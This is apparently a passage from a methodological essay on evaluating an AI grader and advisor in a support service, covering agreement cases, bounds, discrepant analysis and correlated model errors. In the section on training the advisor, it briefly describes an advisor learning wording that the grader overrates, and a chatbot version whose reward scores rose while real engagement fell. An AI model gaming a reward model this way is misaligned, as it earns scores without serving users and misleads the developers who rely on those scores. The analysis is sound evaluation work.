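The support service can estimate Δ without bias because shared advice cancels out of the comparison. For the same reason, the estimate cannot show whether better advice exists where the grader and advisor agree. In each of those 90,000 cases, the service gives the recommendation both systems prefer and never tries the other four.

### Two worlds with the same data

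Two worlds could be identical in the disagreement set, D, and the shared advice could resolve 70% of agreement cases in both. In the first world, the other four recommendations would fail in every agreement case, while in the second, one of the four would always succeed.

In an agreement case the service gives a0(x) with probability 1, so for each row of the log

Probability of a row = P(x) × 1 × P(Y | x, a0(x))

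This formula doesn't depend on how the other four recommendations would have done, so each possible log has the same probability in both worlds. The grader's scores don't help tell the two worlds apart either, because the grader computes them before any outcome exists.

Anything an analyst calculates from the log therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world will detect the second world only 5% of the time. In the first world the service can't do better than the shared advice, but in the second, switching would raise the overall resolution rate by 0.90 × (100% − 70%) = 27 percentage points. Any estimate of the potential gain will be off by at least 13.5 points in one of the two worlds, however long the log is.

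Neither extreme is likely, but the argument also holds for less extreme pairs. The log would be the same whether the alternative would resolve 60% or 80% of the cases where grader and advisor agree.

### Five things the experiment leaves open

| Subject | What the service knows after the experiment | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | The shared advice fails in about 27,000 agreement cases | How many of these another recommendation would have resolved |
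| The grader's scores in agreement cases | Whether the score of the shared advice matches its resolution rate | Whether the other four scores are accurate, or even in the right order |
| Third options in D | How the grader's choice compares with the advisor's | How the other three recommendations would do |
| A later grader | The value of its choices where the service has already tried them | The value of its other choices |
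| Training on the grader's scores | Whether the grader's top choice beats the advisor's in D | Whether the new answers that training produces are any good |

A shared error occurs when the grader and advisor prefer the same advice but a better alternative exists. When advice they agree on fails, the failure isn't necessarily a shared error, because some problems have no solution among the five recommendations.

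If the grader predicts a 70% chance of success for the shared advice and 60% for its second choice, the log can confirm the 70% but not the 60%. The log would be the same whether the second choice would have resolved all of these cases or none of them.

The grader-following policy leaves 4,500 cases in D unresolved, so the three recommendations that neither system prefers could raise its overall rate by up to 4.5 points.

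### Reusing the data for a later grader

Developers will probably build another grader, and some of its disagreements with the advisor will fall outside the old D. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that the data can identify and a part from cases where the policy would give advice that the logging policy never gave. They estimate the first part by ordinary weighting and bound the second. The simplest bounds, which econometricians call Manski bounds, come from filling in the lowest and highest possible outcomes for those cases.

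Suppose a later grader disagrees with the advisor in 8,000 of the 100,000 cases, and where the two graders agree on a replacement, it is five points better than the advisor's choice.

| Where the later grader differs from the advisor | Cases | Contribution to its value difference |
|---|---|---|
| In D, with the same choice as the first grader | 5,000 | +0.25 points |
| In D, with a third recommendation | 1,000 | −0.5 to +0.5 points |
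| In the old agreement region | 2,000 | −1.4 to +0.6 points |
| Total | 8,000 | −1.65 to +1.35 points |

The last range is lopsided because the advisor already resolves 70% of those cases, so different advice could lose more resolutions than it could gain. The total could be positive or negative, even though the service has good data for most of the new grader's disagreements. If the grader departed from the old data in only 100 agreement cases, the unknown part would range from −0.07 to +0.03 points, and the old experiment would be nearly enough.

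The service can randomize only in the 3,000 uncovered cases and reuse the old outcomes for the other 5,000, as long as customers and products haven't changed much and the new grader wasn't trained on those outcomes.

### Training an advisor on the grader's scores

With a fixed menu of five recommendations, a grader that wins in D can be a good source of rewards for training the next advisor. If developers train the advisor until it always picks the highest-scoring recommendation, it becomes the grader-following policy, whose value the experiment has already measured.

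Free text is different, because training produces answers that were not among the candidates. Suppose the top candidates in the experiment scored about 0.7, and the advisor learns to write answers that score 0.9. The service has no outcome data for answers like these. Their higher scores may come from better advice or from wording that the grader overrates, and training will produce both. The chatbot developers in the CharacterFlywheel project ran into this problem when one version reduced engagement even though their reward model gave it clearly higher scores.

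Training also reinforces errors that the grader and advisor share, because the grader rewards the advisor for giving bad recommendations that both prefer. The disagreement rate usually falls during training, but this only means that the advisor has become more like the grader. Developers should treat the trained advisor as a new policy and compare it with the old one in a new experiment.

### Why success in D does not carry over

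A grader with better judgement in 10,000 difficult cases is not necessarily reliable in easier ones, because D is not a random sample of cases. Rodger and colleagues warn that discordant patients may differ from others, and their warning applies in full to any use of the result outside D.

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, found such differences in a trial of EchoGo Pro, software that looks for coronary artery disease in ultrasound images of the heart under stress. The data covered 854 patients. The software rejected 222 scans because of poor image quality, and clinicians could not reach a conclusion on another seven. In the remaining 625 cases, software and clinician agreed on 512, or 82%. (The paper's headline figure of 60% counts the rejected scans in the denominator.)

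| | Agreement (512 patients) | Disagreement (113 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cardiovascular risk factors | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| High blood pressure | 50% | 63% |
| Diabetes | 18% | 27% |
| Known coronary artery disease | 17% | 29% |

If researchers showed that the software was right in most of the 113 disagreements, their finding would apply to a group with more illness than the rest. The software might read these patients' scans well and still miss a subtle sign in healthier patients that clinicians also miss. Mahdavi and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so their data can't show how often this happens.

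In an accompanying survey about AI tools in general, cardiologists attributed disagreements mainly to the tools' inability to consider a patient's history, other illnesses and wider clinical context. If they are right, disagreements will be concentrated where one side has information the other lacks, and cases where both lack the same information would tend to be agreements.

### How often two models make the same mistake

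The disagreement rate doesn't show how often the grader and advisor make the same mistake. Suppose that whenever they disagree, exactly one of them picks the best recommendation, and each does so in half of these cases. If each is wrong in 5% of all cases and they never make the same mistake, they disagree in 10%. If each is wrong in 20% and they make the same mistake in 15%, they also disagree in 10%. An experiment on the disagreement cases would give the same result in both situations, but in the second, one agreement in six is a shared error.

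*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a useful way to measure this. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. This share would be 0% in the first situation above and 60% in the second. The paper also estimates how often other models would give the same wrong answer to the question, because some wrong answers are common even among unrelated models.

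On tests with known answers, language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weak models can make a vote lose to the best one, but would not explain such a low score, because with independent errors, a majority of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

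Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction. These figures therefore overstate how much the models' reasoning has in common.

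*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the closest agreement between related models and, more surprisingly, between models with no publicly stated connection. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and a Google model and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.9%. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. A better advisor and a better grader may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

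None of these studies compared an advisor with a grader of its advice, and choosing between recommendations is different from answering exam questions. But they show that developers shouldn't assume the two models' errors are independent, especially if both started from the same base model or learned from the same human ratings. If the raters preferred confident answers, for example, the advisor may recommend a quick fix and the grader may score it highly when the customer needs a specialist.

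### The lesson of discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories once made a mistake, called discrepant analysis, that developers could easily repeat. When DNA-based tests for chlamydia appeared, the usual reference was to grow the bacterium in a culture, which missed some infections. Green, Black and Johnson explain that a sensitive new test would find many of these missed infections, which would count as false positives. Laboratories responded by running further tests on specimens where the culture and the new test disagreed, and used the results to correct the reference.

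The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people, in which the true condition of each is known:

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
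| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

Discrepant analysis rechecks only the nine people in the middle two rows and assumes that the tests were right about the other 211. The result would be that 46 people have the condition and the new test found 45 of them, a sensitivity of 98%. But both tests were wrong about seven of those 211 people, six of whom have the condition. 51 people actually have it and the new test found 44 of them, so its sensitivity is 86%.

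Rechecking can only move results from disagreement to agreement. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin to settle the conflicts would make the tests appear to agree more.

Defenders of discrepant analysis claimed that its estimates of specificity (the share of healthy people with a negative result) were usually less biased than those based on culture alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this defence and called the method biased and unscientific. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete or perfect reference and reported that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended.

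Of the nine rechecked people, the new test was right about eight and the older test about one, so the new test gave seven more correct results among the 220. This difference is exact for the tested group if the recheck is accurate, although FDA writes that such data can't show how much more often one test is right. The seven people both tests got wrong don't affect the difference, just as shared advice cancels out of Δ. The nine results can't provide either test's sensitivity or specificity.

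Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor proposed giving the reference test to everyone who is positive on either screening test. In FDA's example, that is 49 people. The new test found 44 true cases and the older one found 40, so the ratio of their sensitivities is 44/40 = 1.10. The total number of people with the condition cancels out of this ratio, so researchers can calculate it without checking the 171 people who were negative on both tests. But they would have to check at least some of those people to tell whether the two sensitivities are 86% and 78% or much lower.

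The usual estimate of the ratio can be biased when people take only one test first. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) discusses a cervical cancer trial in which more women withdrew if they had to begin with a sample taken by a clinician than if they could take their own. If the women who withdrew had a higher risk of cancer, the clinician's test had fewer cases to find, which would bias the estimate. A service avoids this problem if it runs the advisor and grader on every case before customers can react.

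The FDA says researchers must apply a true reference standard to at least some of the people on whom the tests agree to estimate sensitivity and specificity without bias. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions of discrepant analysis that also check some agreements, but say further research is needed to show whether these versions remove enough of the bias.

An advice service has one advantage over the laboratories. It observes the outcome of the shared advice in every agreement case, so it knows that 30% of these cases fail. The equivalent mistake would be to treat agreement as proof that the shared advice was the best available, for instance by using all agreement cases as correct examples when training the next grader.

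### The selective-labels problem

Researchers who study automated decisions call a version of this problem selective labels. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. If it trains a model on past borrowers, its data include no outcomes for the applicants it turned away, who probably differ from borrowers in ways the application form doesn't record.

An advice service observes an outcome in every case, but only for the advice it served. The outcomes for the other four recommendations are missing, as in the bank's case. Randomizing in D supplies the missing outcomes for one recommendation, and only within D. The labels everywhere else remain as selective as before.

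Banks can sometimes learn from differences between loan officers, since a lenient officer approves applicants whom a strict one would refuse. An advisor that always makes the same choice provides no such variation. Earlier versions of the advisor might, if they gave different recommendations in cases where the grader and the current advisor now agree. The outcomes already recorded from those versions can suggest errors that the grader and advisor share, but changes in customers or products over time can bias the comparison.

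### Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes

Manski bounds require almost no assumptions, but across the whole agreement region they merely reproduce the range from 0 to 27 points. To narrow it, an analyst has to assume something about advice the service didn't give. Khan and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar mean outcomes. For a given piece of advice a and any two cases x and x′:

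|μ(x,a) − μ(x′,a)| ≤ L × distance(x,x′)

L limits how quickly the mean outcome can change from case to case. So each case where the service gave advice a limits how well a could work in nearby cases, and the analyst keeps the tightest limits.

Suppose the shared advice resolves 70% of a certain kind of agreement case, and the analyst wants to know how many recommendation B would resolve. The service has given B only in other cases. The nearest are at a distance of 0.1, and B resolves 60% of those nearest cases.

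| L | Possible resolution rate of B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% to 65% |
| 1 | 50% to 70% |
| 2 | 40% to 80% |
| 4 or more | 20% to 100%, or wider |

If L is below 1, B is worse than the shared advice. If L is 2, B could be better by ten points.

The data can't determine which value of L is right. An analyst can calculate how quickly outcomes change among cases where the service gave B, but this gives only a minimum for L, because outcomes may change faster elsewhere. Even the minimum can be hard to estimate. In one test by Khan and colleagues, the fitted model was consistent with L = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 cases but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. They recommend working out how large L can get before the decision changes, then asking whether people who know the subject find a smaller value plausible.

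They also tested the method on news articles that Yahoo! had shown to users at random. They simulated a site that had stopped showing weaker articles to users who were unlikely to click, and tried to predict what the click rate would be if the site showed them to more of these users. A fitted model's predictions were too high. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski bounds, depending on how many cases lacked data. At larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the randomized data.

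That dataset described each user with five numbers. Distances between support conversations are much harder to define. Two customers may describe the same fault in nearly the same words, but if one has an older router, the advice that works for the other may fail. L would have to be very large to allow for this, and the bounds would then be almost as wide as before. Khan and colleagues warn that the bounds also become loose when each case has many features, since most cases are then far apart. Assuming smoothness is more useful for a service that describes each case with a few well-understood measurements.

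### Expert audits

Developers can also ask experts to look for better advice in a random sample of cases where the grader and advisor agree. If experts preferred another recommendation in 30 of 300 cases, their estimated rate of disagreement with the shared advice would be 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. This equals the rate of shared errors only if the experts are right. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians' ratings favoured the AI tool more clearly than patients' outcomes did. Experts may also miss the same errors as the models, particularly if both models learned from similar experts' ratings.

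The experts should see only what the advisor knew at the time. They should review successes as well as the 27,000 failures, even though a case that ended well can't end better, because the service can't tell in advance which cases will fail and has to choose advice for a whole group of similar cases. Suppose the shared advice resolves 70% of a group, and an alternative would resolve three-quarters of those cases and half of the rest. An expert who saw only the failures would recommend the alternative, although it would lower the group's resolution rate from 70% to 67.5%.

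Audits are most useful for choosing what to test. If experts prefer a different recommendation in some cases where the grader and advisor agree, the service can randomize between the two recommendations in those cases. A second grader, ideally with a different base model and training data, can also identify such cases.

### What an exploration floor adds

An exploration floor is a small minimum probability of serving each alternative in the agreement region. Suppose the service moves 100 of its 1,000 exploratory serves to that region and picks at random among the four alternatives. In D, e(x) falls from 0.1 to 0.09, and the standard error of Δ rises by about 5%, from 0.167 to 0.175 points. The chance of detecting the true effect falls from about 85% to 82%. The serves moved to the agreement region add no noise themselves, because agreement cases have zero weight in the estimate.

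In return, the service can estimate the average resolution rate of the alternatives to within about 10 percentage points, which is easily enough to tell the two imaginary worlds apart. If one of the four alternatives always worked, about 25 or more of the 100 serves would succeed, whereas in the other world none would.

More realistic differences are harder to detect, because the average over four alternatives can be low even when one of them is very good. If 20 of the 100 serves succeeded, every alternative might work 20% of the time, or one alternative, not necessarily the same one each time, might work 80% of the time while the other three always failed. A very low average rules out a large gain, because the highest of four resolution rates can't exceed four times their average. With no successes in 100 serves, the average is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The best alternative then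 averages less than 12%, and the possible improvement falls from 27 points to about 11.

A floor can also miss a large error in a small group. Suppose that in 4,500 agreement cases, the shared advice resolves 30% and recommendation B would resolve 90%. Switching these cases to B would resolve 2,700 more of them, over five times the gain from following the grader in D. But each alternative has a propensity of only 100/(90,000 × 4), or about 0.03%, so the service would give B about once in this group. A random audit of 300 agreement cases would include about 15 from the group. If the experts noticed the pattern, giving B in 20 of the group's cases would resolve about 18, compared with six under the shared advice.

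The floor gives every alternative a positive propensity, so the service could use the data to evaluate any later grader without bias, but the estimates would be far too noisy. Across the 2,000 agreement cases where the later grader above prefers something new, the service would have given the grader's preferred alternative about 0.6 times in total on average, and each of those serves would have a weight of 3,600.

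If random alternatives resolve 20% of agreement cases on average, serving them 100 times will also leave about 50 more customers without a solution than the shared advice would. In D, the same number of serves would help about five more customers on average. As in D, the service should leave out cases where a wrong recommendation could do serious harm.

I would therefore use a random floor mainly to check for widespread errors, and devote part of the 100 serves to alternatives that experts or a second grader prefer. Cutting the random serves from 100 to 50 widens the margin of error for the average alternative from ±10 to ±14 points. The other 50 can test a few specific suggestions, and the service can add serves where early results are promising.
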